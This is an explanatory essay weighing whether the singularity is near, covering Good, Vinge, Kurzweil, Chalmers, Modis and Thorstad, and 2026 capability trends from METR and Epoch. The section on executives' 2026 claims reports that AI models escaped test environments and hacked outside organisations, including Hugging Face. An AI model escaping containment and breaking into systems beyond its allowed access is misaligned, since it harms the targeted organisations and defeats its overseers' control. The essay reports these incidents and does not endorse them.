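# Is the singularity inevitable or overhyped, and how much of the research will come from universities and open inquiry?

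## What the singularity means and what research it would take

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress, driven by machines more intelligent than people, becomes too fast for people to predict or control. The idea dates back to at least the 1950s. In a 1958 tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. For decades, mostly mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers discussed the idea.

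In 2026 the heads of AI companies began to announce that the singularity had arrived. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said on a podcast in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and that Elon Musk, who runs a rival company, has said much the same since January. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a speech with a similar message at the International Monetary Fund in October. In *Import AI 477*, the newsletter in which he published the speech, Clark (2026) calls it evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". Many researchers disagree, partly over the facts and partly over what "singularity" means.

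### Three meanings

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) listed nine meanings of "singularity" then in use and sorted the main ones into three groups: an intelligence explosion, a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, and accelerating change.

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough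 to tell them how to keep it under control. This mechanism is now called recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI does the research that produces its more capable successors. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes the singularity as the supposed end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement as what drives the process.

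Good's argument has a gap, because a machine that could design a better machine would start an "explosion" only if each improvement led to enough further improvements. Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on the risks of AI, compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which keeps growing only if each event triggers, on average, more than one further event of similar size. If each improvement led to an average of 0.9 more, a single improvement would start a run of about ten before the process died out. At an average of 1.1, the process would keep growing until it met some physical limit.

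The idea of the singularity as a prediction horizon comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that greater-than-human intelligence might come from computers, large networks, close links between computers and their users, or biological improvements to the human brain. He was mainly concerned with the consequence, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules." People forecast the future by assuming that humans will go on shaping it, and after this point something else would. Vinge held that the singularity required superhuman intelligence, and that very fast progress without it would produce only a glut of technical riches.

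The strong version of this thesis is that the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky sets it out with the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played as well as it does. The strong version seems to go too far, because a spectator who cannot predict any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will probably win.

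Most people know the singularity as accelerating change, a meaning they met through the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), describes a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil based this prediction on long-run trends in technology, above all in computing. He also expected people to merge with their machines, which separates him from Vinge. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he grants that present minds cannot comprehend the change but thinks people will enhance their own minds quickly enough to adapt to it.

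None of the three needs anything to become infinite, though the word suggests it. Sandberg discusses a simple growth equation that shows the difference. Let X be the stock of knowledge, and let it grow at the rate

X′ = gX^φ

where g is a constant and φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential: X doubles at regular intervals and is finite at every date. If φ is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. With φ = 2 the doubling times halve, so that if the first takes ten years, the next takes five, the next two and a half, and the whole endless series fits inside twenty years. That is a singularity in the mathematician's sense. Hardly anyone believes that it would literally happen, and Kurzweil says outright that he uses the word as a metaphor and that growth rates would stay finite. Sandberg complains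 that readers take the term literally and then dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. His own view is that a model which runs to infinity can still describe the approach well, and then stop applying when some factor outside it takes over.

The three ideas support one another in their mild forms, but Yudkowsky argues that their strong forms conflict. For example, a forecaster might predict what computers will be like in 2099 by extending Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, past the arrival of superhuman AI. That would contradict the strong reading of Vinge, that no such prediction is possible, and the strong reading of Good, that progress stops following the old trend as soon as machines do the designing.

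Whether Altman's July 2026 remark that "we are in the singularity" is true depends on the definition. If it means that technological progress is speeding itself up, the remark is defensible, since Anthropic, for one, says that Claude already helps to build more powerful AI. It is also not very new, since Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the world was in the early stages of the transition. In Good's sense, the remark is false, because no machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual task, and people still direct the research. Altman has been more careful in writing. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, a guide for the newspaper *Business Standard*, cites a June 2025 essay in which Altman wrote of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said that this was not the same as an AI system updating its own code with complete autonomy.

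In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considers several definitions of the singularity and argues that we have not reached it under any of them. He says people have not merged with AI through brain interfaces and can still see some way ahead. He also argues that growth has not escaped human control, because people could shut the systems off but mostly choose not to, out of greed. This last argument is weaker than the others, because people's ability to stop something does not tell us whether they will.

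### Possible, near, inevitable, good

People who say the singularity is coming may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

The singularity is *possible* if machines could exceed human intelligence and the process would then go as Good or Vinge described. Arguments about minds and physical limits matter here. Vinge took the doubts seriously. He mentioned the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued against thinking machines, and a minority view among computer scientists that single neurons do far more calculation than most people suppose. If that view was right, he thought, the computers of 1992 might have been as much as ten billion times less powerful than a brain, and the singularity might never come.

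To say the singularity is *near* is to make a claim about dates. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and Kurzweil puts the singularity around 2045. Many forecasts quoted in discussions of the singularity are about a lesser achievement, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a system that can do the full range of intellectual work about as well as people can. A system could reach that level without setting off a runaway increase in intelligence.

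The claim that the singularity is *inevitable* is about politics and competition. Vinge argues that if the singularity can happen, it will, because each advance in automation gives such an economic and military advantage that a country that bans such advances only ensures that somebody else gets them first. Inevitability in this sense doesn't imply any particular date, and the singularity could be near without being inevitable. Shivam reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked governments to prepare tools for slowing the most advanced AI development in case that is ever needed, so they presumably believe it can be slowed.

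The pioneers disagreed about whether the singularity would be desirable. Good wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Kurzweil called the coming epoch neither utopian nor dystopian, though he plainly looks forward to it. Vinge, whom Sandberg credits with coining the term, thought the singularity was close and unstoppable, but also that it could go "pretty bad", with human extinction among the possibilities and perhaps not the worst of them.

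### How developers make an AI model

A *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its *parameters* or *weights*. To make a language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, developers start with random parameters and an enormous collection of text. The computer uses the parameters to predict the next word in a passage (strictly, the next fragment of a word), compares the prediction with the real text, and shifts each parameter very slightly to make the right word more probable. After training on trillions of words, the model can write grammatically, recall facts and work through many problems. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on tasks such as mathematics and programming. A person or another program scores each attempt at these tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

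A finished model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. This is why experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) answer no, saying that AI cannot yet learn "on the run" or make itself smarter. But a model can still write code and run experiments that help developers train the next model. Recursive self-improvement needs only this kind of work, as long as AI can do enough of it.

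*Compute* is the amount of calculation that developers use to train, test or run AI systems, and training takes a great deal of it. Developers can get a better model by using more compute or by finding better methods. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that gives the same result with less compute, or a better result with the same compute. If a new training procedure reaches last year's test scores with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. In principle, a group with a tenth of a rival's compute could keep up by using methods ten times as efficient, but finding and testing such methods also takes compute. Much of the dispute about universities and companies is over how much compute that work requires.

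The companies with the most compute are the *frontier laboratories*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models of their time.

### The research that remains

Research towards more capable AI falls into four kinds, which need different people and very different amounts of money.

*New learning methods* are changes in how a model is built or how it learns. I. J. Good thought that designers would first have to understand more about the brain, human thought, or both. He also guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". The field has since moved in that direction, and today's language models are artificial neural networks. Vinge expected the software to come only after many false starts and much experimentation. A small group can come up with a new learning method and try it on a small model.

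*Engineering at scale* turns the idea into a large working system. Engineers have to collect and clean the data, split the calculation among many thousands of chips and keep it running when some of them fail. A method that works on a small model may not help a large one, and only someone with a large enough computer can test whether it does.

*Chips* are the third kind, which covers both designing better chips and building the factories that produce them. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* treats these as separate feedback loops, alongside a software loop that includes learning methods and much of the engineering. AI would probably automate the software loop first and chip production last. The software loop also has the shortest delay, the time it takes to train new models, while chip production has the longest, the time it takes to build new factories. An explosion might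 run on software alone, or it might also need better chip technology, or all three loops. The more loops it needs, the slower it would be and the more industries it would involve.

*Testing and safety* research measures what models can do, checks whether they do what their developers intend and looks for ways to keep them under control. It addresses Good's proviso that the machine be docile. Self-improvement also depends on testing, because a system must be able to distinguish a better successor from a worse one in order to improve. Zhang and colleagues note that even the more sophisticated self-improving systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, still rely on outside tests and on criteria that people designed.

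All four kinds are relevant to Good's singularity. Kurzweil's would also take research in biology and nanotechnology, which he counts on to join brains to computers. Vinge, too, saw routes other than AI alone. He suggested projects that would combine people and computers, such as human-computer teams at chess tournaments and better tools for group work over networks, and said the computer science departments of 1993 could do such research.

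### University research and open inquiry

*Open inquiry* is research whose methods and results are published so that anyone can check and build on them. It can happen anywhere, including at companies, so whether research is open is a separate question from who employs the researchers.

Universities and companies both do open and closed research. In 2023 a group at Stanford University published the training data, code and method for Alpaca, a small language model it had built from one of Meta's. Johns Hopkins University runs the Applied Physics Laboratory, which does classified research for the US military. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models today, and anybody could use it. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave test results but withheld the model's size, training data, training method and compute.

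Openness also comes in degrees. A developer that releases *open weights* publishes a trained model's parameters, so others can run and modify the model, but it may withhold the training code and data. A university group can then study how the model behaves and adapt it to new uses, but may be unable to repeat the training or find out which of the developer's choices made the model good.

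## The case that the singularity is near

Ray Kurzweil has been predicting a near singularity for more than two decades. In books published in 1999 and 2005, he wrote that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and he has kept to that date. He expects the singularity in 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which is critical of him, quotes his prediction that by then "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold".

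### The law of accelerating returns

The forecasts rest on a general theory of technology that Kurzweil set out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). It begins with a feedback loop in which people use each generation of tools to make the next, so better tools bring the next improvement sooner. For example, engineers design computers on computers, and a faster computer helps them design an even faster one. As a technology gets cheaper and more useful, people also spend more on improving it, which speeds up progress further.

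Kurzweil gives a small model of this for computing. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these give

W′ = kW

where k is a constant. This is the growth equation of the previous section with φ equal to 1, so computing power doubles at regular intervals. He then adds N, the amount people spend on computing, which grows exponentially too:

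W′ = kNW

Now the percentage growth rate, kN, rises every year, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. The weak point is the assumption that each advance is no harder to find than the one before. If advances get harder to find, φ falls below 1, and keeping up a regular doubling takes more and more spending.

Kurzweil accepts that every technology runs into limits. Each follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. But he argues that another technology takes over when the old one nears its limits, so that a chain of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. They used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per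 dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

Kurzweil also applies the law to technological progress as a whole, whose rate he thinks doubles every decade. If the first decade runs at double today's speed, it brings 20 years of progress at today's rate. The second, at four times today's speed, brings 40, and the first five years of the third, at eight times, bring another 40. That makes a hundred years of progress in 25 calendar years, which is Kurzweil's figure. The same sum over a whole century gives 20,460, his "twenty thousand years of progress". This method somewhat overstates progress because it applies the speed reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade.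 If the rate rises smoothly, a hundred years of progress takes 30 years and the century brings about 15,000. The conclusion depends far more on whether the rate really doubles every ten years, and "progress" is much harder to measure than the speed of a calculator.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 20 million billion calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2023, and the capacity of the whole human race by about 2049. He acknowledged that fast computers are not necessarily intelligent, and for the software he looked mainly to scanning the brain and copying its design. He thought that once a machine reached the human level it would "soar past it", because machines are faster than neurons and can share what they have learned in seconds. He asked the reader to imagine a thousand scientists, each a thousand times as intelligent as today's and thinking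 a thousand times as fast. A year would be like a millennium to them, and one of the first things they would work on is improving their own intelligence.

### Chosen milestones and S-curves

To argue that progress in general is speeding up, Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, lists the major events in the history of life and technology and plots the time from each to the next. Two billion years separate the origin of life from the first complex cells, and fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall close to a straight line.

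The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had already asked, in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), whether trends like this just connect arbitrarily chosen milestones. Kurzweil answers in the book that the trend does not depend on his own choices, because he found the same acceleration when he combined fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan.

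Most of that data came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who was unconvinced. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) writes that one of the lists reached him without dates, so he added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third came from a biology professor's class assignment on the internet. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was an average of thirteen of the others.

Even fifteen good lists could share a bias. People remember recent events better than remote ones, and *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) suggests that this alone might explain why milestones crowd towards the present. If so, someone drawing up the list in the 1950s would have seen the same crowding just as clearly. The plot's geometry supports this suspicion. Its straight line means that the gap between one event and the next is always roughly the same fraction of the event's age. Events then pile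 up without limit as they approach the date at which age is zero, which in Kurzweil's plot is the present. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* points out that the curve is a hyperbola, which runs to infinity at a definite date, and that Kurzweil seems not to have noticed this.

Kurzweil has a better answer to the charge of selection for computers. In his reply to Lanier, he says that adding more machines to his graphs only makes the trends clearer, and asks whether anybody imagines that some device of 1901 offered better value than those of 2001. This refutes the charge for computing, where price and speed are matters of record, but not for the list that runs from the first cells to the Web.

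Modis's other objection is that nothing real grows exponentially for long. In the standard S-curve, the logistic, the rate of growth depends both on how much has already grown and on how much room is left:

X′ = aX(1 − X/M)

Here M is the ceiling and a sets the speed. While X is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve looks exponential. By the time X reaches 13% of the ceiling, a pure exponential would be 15% too high, a difference Modis thinks most people would notice. He concludes from his studies of American oil production, transistor counts and world population that the "knee" of a curve, where growth begins to affect society seriously, comes at 7 to 13% of the ceiling. By that estimate, at most a fourteenfold increase remains.

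Kurzweil grants that his exponentials will level off eventually, but says that computing will not come near the physical limits on matter and energy this century. Modis replies that a chain of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve that also levels off. This seems right, but it does little to settle the dispute unless someone can say where the larger curve levels off, and Modis's own estimates of such ceilings are not encouraging. In 2012 he expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% of people to a ceiling of 33% in ten years, followed by a long lull, but most people there are now online.

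Modis did propose one test that can now be checked. He fitted both kinds of curve to his milestones and predicted when the next ones would arrive. On the exponential, they were due in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with new milestones every six days by 2022. On the S-curve, the next two were due in 2033 and 2078. Modis later wrote in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the exponential's milestones had appeared. But he also decides what counts as a milestone, so a defender of Kurzweil could propose the advances in neural networks after 2012. Infinite change did not arrive in 2022, so the exponential curve through these data is wrong. Kurzweil never relied on that curve for his date of 2045, which comes from computing. Modis also allows that the 2033 milestone could turn out to be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

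### Chalmers's argument

A person could reject every one of these curves and still expect superintelligence. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took I. J. Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines and broke it into premises, so that critics could see exactly what they had to deny. Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

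1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the result would be AI. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, ought to be able to do it faster. Some philosophers deny that the brain works like a computer program, but Chalmers replies that most of them still think it is some kind of mechanism, which engineers could also use. Others object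 that a simulated brain would not really understand anything. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a system with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

Whether the second premise holds depends on how people create AI. Some methods are hard to improve on. Simulating a brain more faithfully doesn't make it more intelligent, and human reproduction keeps producing human-level intelligence without improving on it. But if AI comes from machine learning, developers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Today's leading systems do come from machine learning, so the premise is easier to accept now than it was in 2010. An opponent would have to argue that human intelligence happens to be at or near a limit, either on intelligence itself or on what people can build.

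Chalmers expects the most promising objections to target the third premise. This premise depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its maker, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. But if, as Chalmers supposes in stating the objection, a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain approaches only about 21%, and there is no intelligence explosion. We can't determine by philosophical argument which of these cases is closer to the truth.

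Some critics deny that intelligence is a single thing that a machine could have more of. Chalmers therefore restates the argument without assuming that it is. His version needs only an ability that helps a system build successors with more of that ability, and a link from it to abilities people care about. He uses programming as an example. If people can build systems that program better than they do, and those systems can do the same, programming ability will explode, and various kinds of reasoning may improve with it. He warns that other abilities may not. The capacity to do science seems more likely to improve than the capacity to be happy.

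The paper drew 26 commentaries, and Chalmers published a long reply to them. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the singularity hypothesis, lists Nick Bostrom and the AI researchers Ray Solomonoff and Stuart Russell among its other defenders. He says that a nontrivial minority of AI researchers endorse it.

Chalmers's argument is a better case for a possible singularity than for a near one. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He wrote that human-level AI before about 2040 would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. Unlike Kurzweil, he thought the main obstacle was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Anyone who believes developers have since found them can accept his premises but expect earlier dates.

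### What the executives said in 2026

Like Altman and Musk, Demis Hassabis, co-founder and head of Google DeepMind, spoke of the singularity in 2026. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that in May he said humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity".

The three did not claim quite the same thing. Hassabis's image suggests that most of the climb is still ahead. The Week takes Altman to mean that people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself. Musk, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, pointed to cases where AI systems had exceeded their supposed limits by hacking into outside computer systems and solving open problems in mathematics. An unreleased OpenAI model had escaped a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had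 escaped a test environment and hacked several outside organisations.

These events fit Vinge's 1993 prediction that whatever set off the singularity would probably surprise even the researchers involved. They show what the systems can do, and that their makers failed to contain them, which critics attribute to poor security. But Good's mechanism requires an AI that can build a better AI, and breaking into a computer doesn't demonstrate that ability.

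Bostrom made the case more cautiously, telling an interviewer that AI was showing the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He shared the University of Sydney experts' reservation that AI does not learn as it works. He also compared the singularity to the edge of a black hole, which a traveller can cross without noticing anything. If he is right, the fact that life in 2026 seems ordinary is poor evidence that the singularity is far off, but it is not evidence that the singularity is close.

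Jensen Huang called talk of the singularity and conscious AI speculative and "made up". He runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, so evidently someone can be as involved in the AI business as Altman, profit from it as much, and still not believe the singularity is near.

### The measured trends

Several organisations measure AI progress without relying on executives' claims. The most cited trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a skilled person would take to complete each of a set of tasks, largely in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI model. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert an hour, though the model itself may finish much sooner.

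In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR gave GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of three and a half minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour, GPT-5's about three and a half hours and Claude Opus 4.5's more than five. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected its method in March, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time are nearer four months. Anthropic gives that figure in *When AI builds itself*, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives 4.2 months for the length of task at which models succeed 80% of the time.

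In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It also warned that it can no longer measure such models reliably, because it has too few long tasks to support estimates above 16 hours. In June it called its figures for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, not robust. The best-known trend in the field has therefore become hard to measure at the time when people most want to follow it.

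If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would go from 16 hours to 160, or four working weeks, in about thirteen months. At the older pace of one doubling roughly every seven months, that would take nearly two years. A system that could do a month's work on its own would be a serious research assistant, but it would still fail half the time on tasks with a clear definition of success, which much of research lacks.

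The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score, so that models that never took the same tests can be compared. GPT-4 scored 125.8, OpenAI's o1 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score had risen about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Its data to September 2026 give 14 points a year. Progress thus sped up once and has been steady since, whereas a singularity would need it to keep speeding up. However, the index has no natural unit, and Chalmers notes that rescaling a measure of intelligence can turn an explosion into steady growth, or the reverse. A steady 14 points a year could therefore be consistent with task horizons that keep doubling.

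Scores on individual tests can rise much faster. The ARC-AGI test measures whether a system can teach itself skills that its training did not cover. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the current version in March, the best AI score was about 0.5%. Live Science reports that the best AI system scored 30.2% on 24 July, while people generally score close to 100%. In early September, the foundation measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% under its standard conditions.

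Modis's objection applies to all of these curves, since any of them could be the early part of an S-curve. The neuroscientist Anil Seth made a related point to Live Science. From anywhere on an exponential curve, the part ahead looks impossibly steep and the part behind looks flat, so feeling that we are at a turning point doesn't prove that we are. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil accepts that the curve has the same shape everywhere, but says that growth has explosive effects once it reaches a high enough level. For example, few people noticed when the early internet doubled from 10,000 machines to 20,000.

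Modis's rule that at most a fourteenfold increase follows the knee is no better a guide, because the rule itself gives no way to decide when the knee came. If it came with GPT-4 in 2023, when the public began to take notice, METR's time horizon should have stopped growing at about 49 minutes, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed that two years later. If it came with GPT-5, the ceiling would be about 50 hours, little more than a working week.

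## The case that the singularity is overhyped

One can accept these measurements without expecting a singularity. Some sceptics think that today's kind of AI cannot reach human-level intelligence, while others expect it to go well beyond that level without causing a singularity. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) allows for superhuman AI and argues only against runaway growth. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) divides the idea of a singularity into acceleration, superintelligence and discontinuity, and reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson rejects only the discontinuity. For him, superintelligence would be the next leap in a very long evolutionary process. An argument that answers one sceptic may therefore not answer the others.

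### Undefined, or not here yet

Gary Marcus first complains that, as far as he knows, none of the executives who made the 2026 announcements explained what they meant. To test current AI against Good's definition, he used ten tasks from a bet he had made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. A system as good as the best human should manage all ten, and by his count current AI manages two at most. He also points to what he calls the Klarna effect, in which employers boast that AI lets them cut staff and later quietly hire people again. He notes that a person at OpenAI launched the exercise involved in the Hugging Face break-in, and he thinks the company's ordinary safeguards would have prevented the break-in.

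Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney use a definition of the singularity that requires a machine to improve itself repeatedly and exceed human intelligence. They say today's AI does neither. Even the model that broke into Hugging Face had the same parameters afterwards. They grant that models already generate training data and write code for the software around them, but say that people start and direct this work.

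That concession matters more than they acknowledge, because a model can help build a better successor without changing itself. The important question is how much of the design work people still do. If their share shrinks every year, the claim that "people are still in charge of the process" could remain true until shortly before they no longer were.

In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with George Dvorsky, the novelist Ramez Naam objects to the word "singularity" because it implies a jump to infinity, which hardly anyone means by it. Dvorsky agrees to drop the word but still expects an intelligence explosion.

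So the sceptics are right about the claims of July 2026, at least if "singularity" means what Good or Vinge meant by it, but this tells us little about 2035. Marcus himself thinks superintelligence may come some day, though most likely not this decade, and that forecast needs different arguments from the ones against the 2026 claims.

### No single ladder

Riemer and Peter also doubt that machines could "surpass" people in any general sense. AI outperforms nearly everyone at drafting a contract but is hopeless at some things any child can do. Human intelligence belongs to a living body that has needs and constantly learns by acting in the world, whereas a model has no body, needs or stake in anything. On this view, people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, and we imagine they can only because the systems talk like us.

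Even Thorstad, who rejects the singularity hypothesis, thinks this objection proves less than people suppose. In Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, a podcast recorded in October 2025, he suggests considering machines' results on a hundred IQ tests, school exams and AI benchmarks. If the results on all of them rose at an accelerating rate until they were far beyond any person's, it would not be very reassuring to hear that this wasn't really intelligence. Chalmers restated his argument so that it didn't depend on a single scale of intelligence for the same reason.

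The objection rules out a single moment at which machines overtake people. It also raises the harder question of whether the abilities that AI research needs all improve together. A system might become very good at writing code and still be poor at deciding which problem is worth a year's work.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) argues that AI lacks one such ability, which is to create concepts that transform a field. He wrote after OpenAI had announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts. He accepts that many of the results are correct but says that proving theorems is only part of mathematics. Niels Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois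 then explained why, using the symmetries of an equation's solutions. His concepts transformed algebra, while mathematicians largely forgot Abel's proof. Klainerman sees no evidence that AI can do what Galois did. Training needs a target to score against, and he asks what the target would have been for discovering calculus or quantum mechanics.

This is a good question, but it is a weaker objection than he intends. Evolution had no such target either, yet by selecting for survival and reproduction it produced people who discovered calculus. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects AI to propose insightful definitions as well as proofs within a few years, a prediction that Klainerman calls irresponsible. It is also unclear how much conceptual invention self-improvement needs. A system that kept finding ways to halve the cost of training might improve a great deal without inventing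 concepts as original as Galois's.

### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *MIT Technology Review*. The economist Arnold Kling quotes its central passage in *The Complexity Brake*. Allen and Greaves argue that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so further understanding gets harder. Their main example is the brain. A computer has billions of identical transistors, but evolution has shaped each structure in the brain separately for its own job, and the closer researchers look, the more variation they find. Kling thinks cancer research and macroeconomics have the same problem.

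AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen's argument against human-level AI by 2045. Allen argues that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that researchers could get the software by understanding the brain, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. The complexity brake slows down understanding. Copying also requires understanding, because a scan does not reveal how the parts behave, just as a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy does not explain how it flies. Building from scratch looked a long way off, and Allen saw no sign that AI research was speeding up. AI Impacts replies that the article never measures the distance left or the rate of progress. Without those measurements, the argument cannot establish a date.

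*Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, a post on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, quotes Kurzweil's reply to Allen, in which he denies ever proposing to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He proposed that researchers work out how each type of neuron operates and how the brain's modules connect, then design intelligent systems that use the same methods. He also argued that the brain cannot be as intricate as Allen supposed, because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes. But the genome's size limits only the length of the instructions. A short program can produce behaviour that takes decades to understand, and the same may be true of a short genome.

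Developers have since given a better answer by taking the third route, training large networks without a detailed theory of the brain or of what goes on inside the networks. The complexity brake slows people who must understand a thing before they can make it, and training largely avoids that requirement. The brake has so far failed as an argument against progress in AI, although nobody can check the forecast itself until 2045. It is still a serious objection to the parts of Kurzweil's singularity that depend on neuroscience, such as connecting brains to computers.

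### Thorstad on growth

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument two points that other sceptics dispute: that general intelligence is a coherent idea, and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the growth in intelligence that is supposed to follow.

He first asks how much growth a singularity needs. Its defenders usually have in mind a machine orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years, and even if it doubled every two years, the increase would take 20 years. Most models of an intelligence explosion therefore assume much faster growth. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

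Like Modis, Thorstad points out that fast trends often slow down. A 1960 paper fitted the world's population to a curve that reaches infinity in 2026. It is now 2026, and the population is a little over eight billion. Thorstad concludes that such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow.

One reason to doubt the singularity is that good ideas get harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and Moore's law held only because companies put in more money and people. Thorstad says AI researchers would face the same problem, since the remaining ideas are harder for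 any researcher to find.

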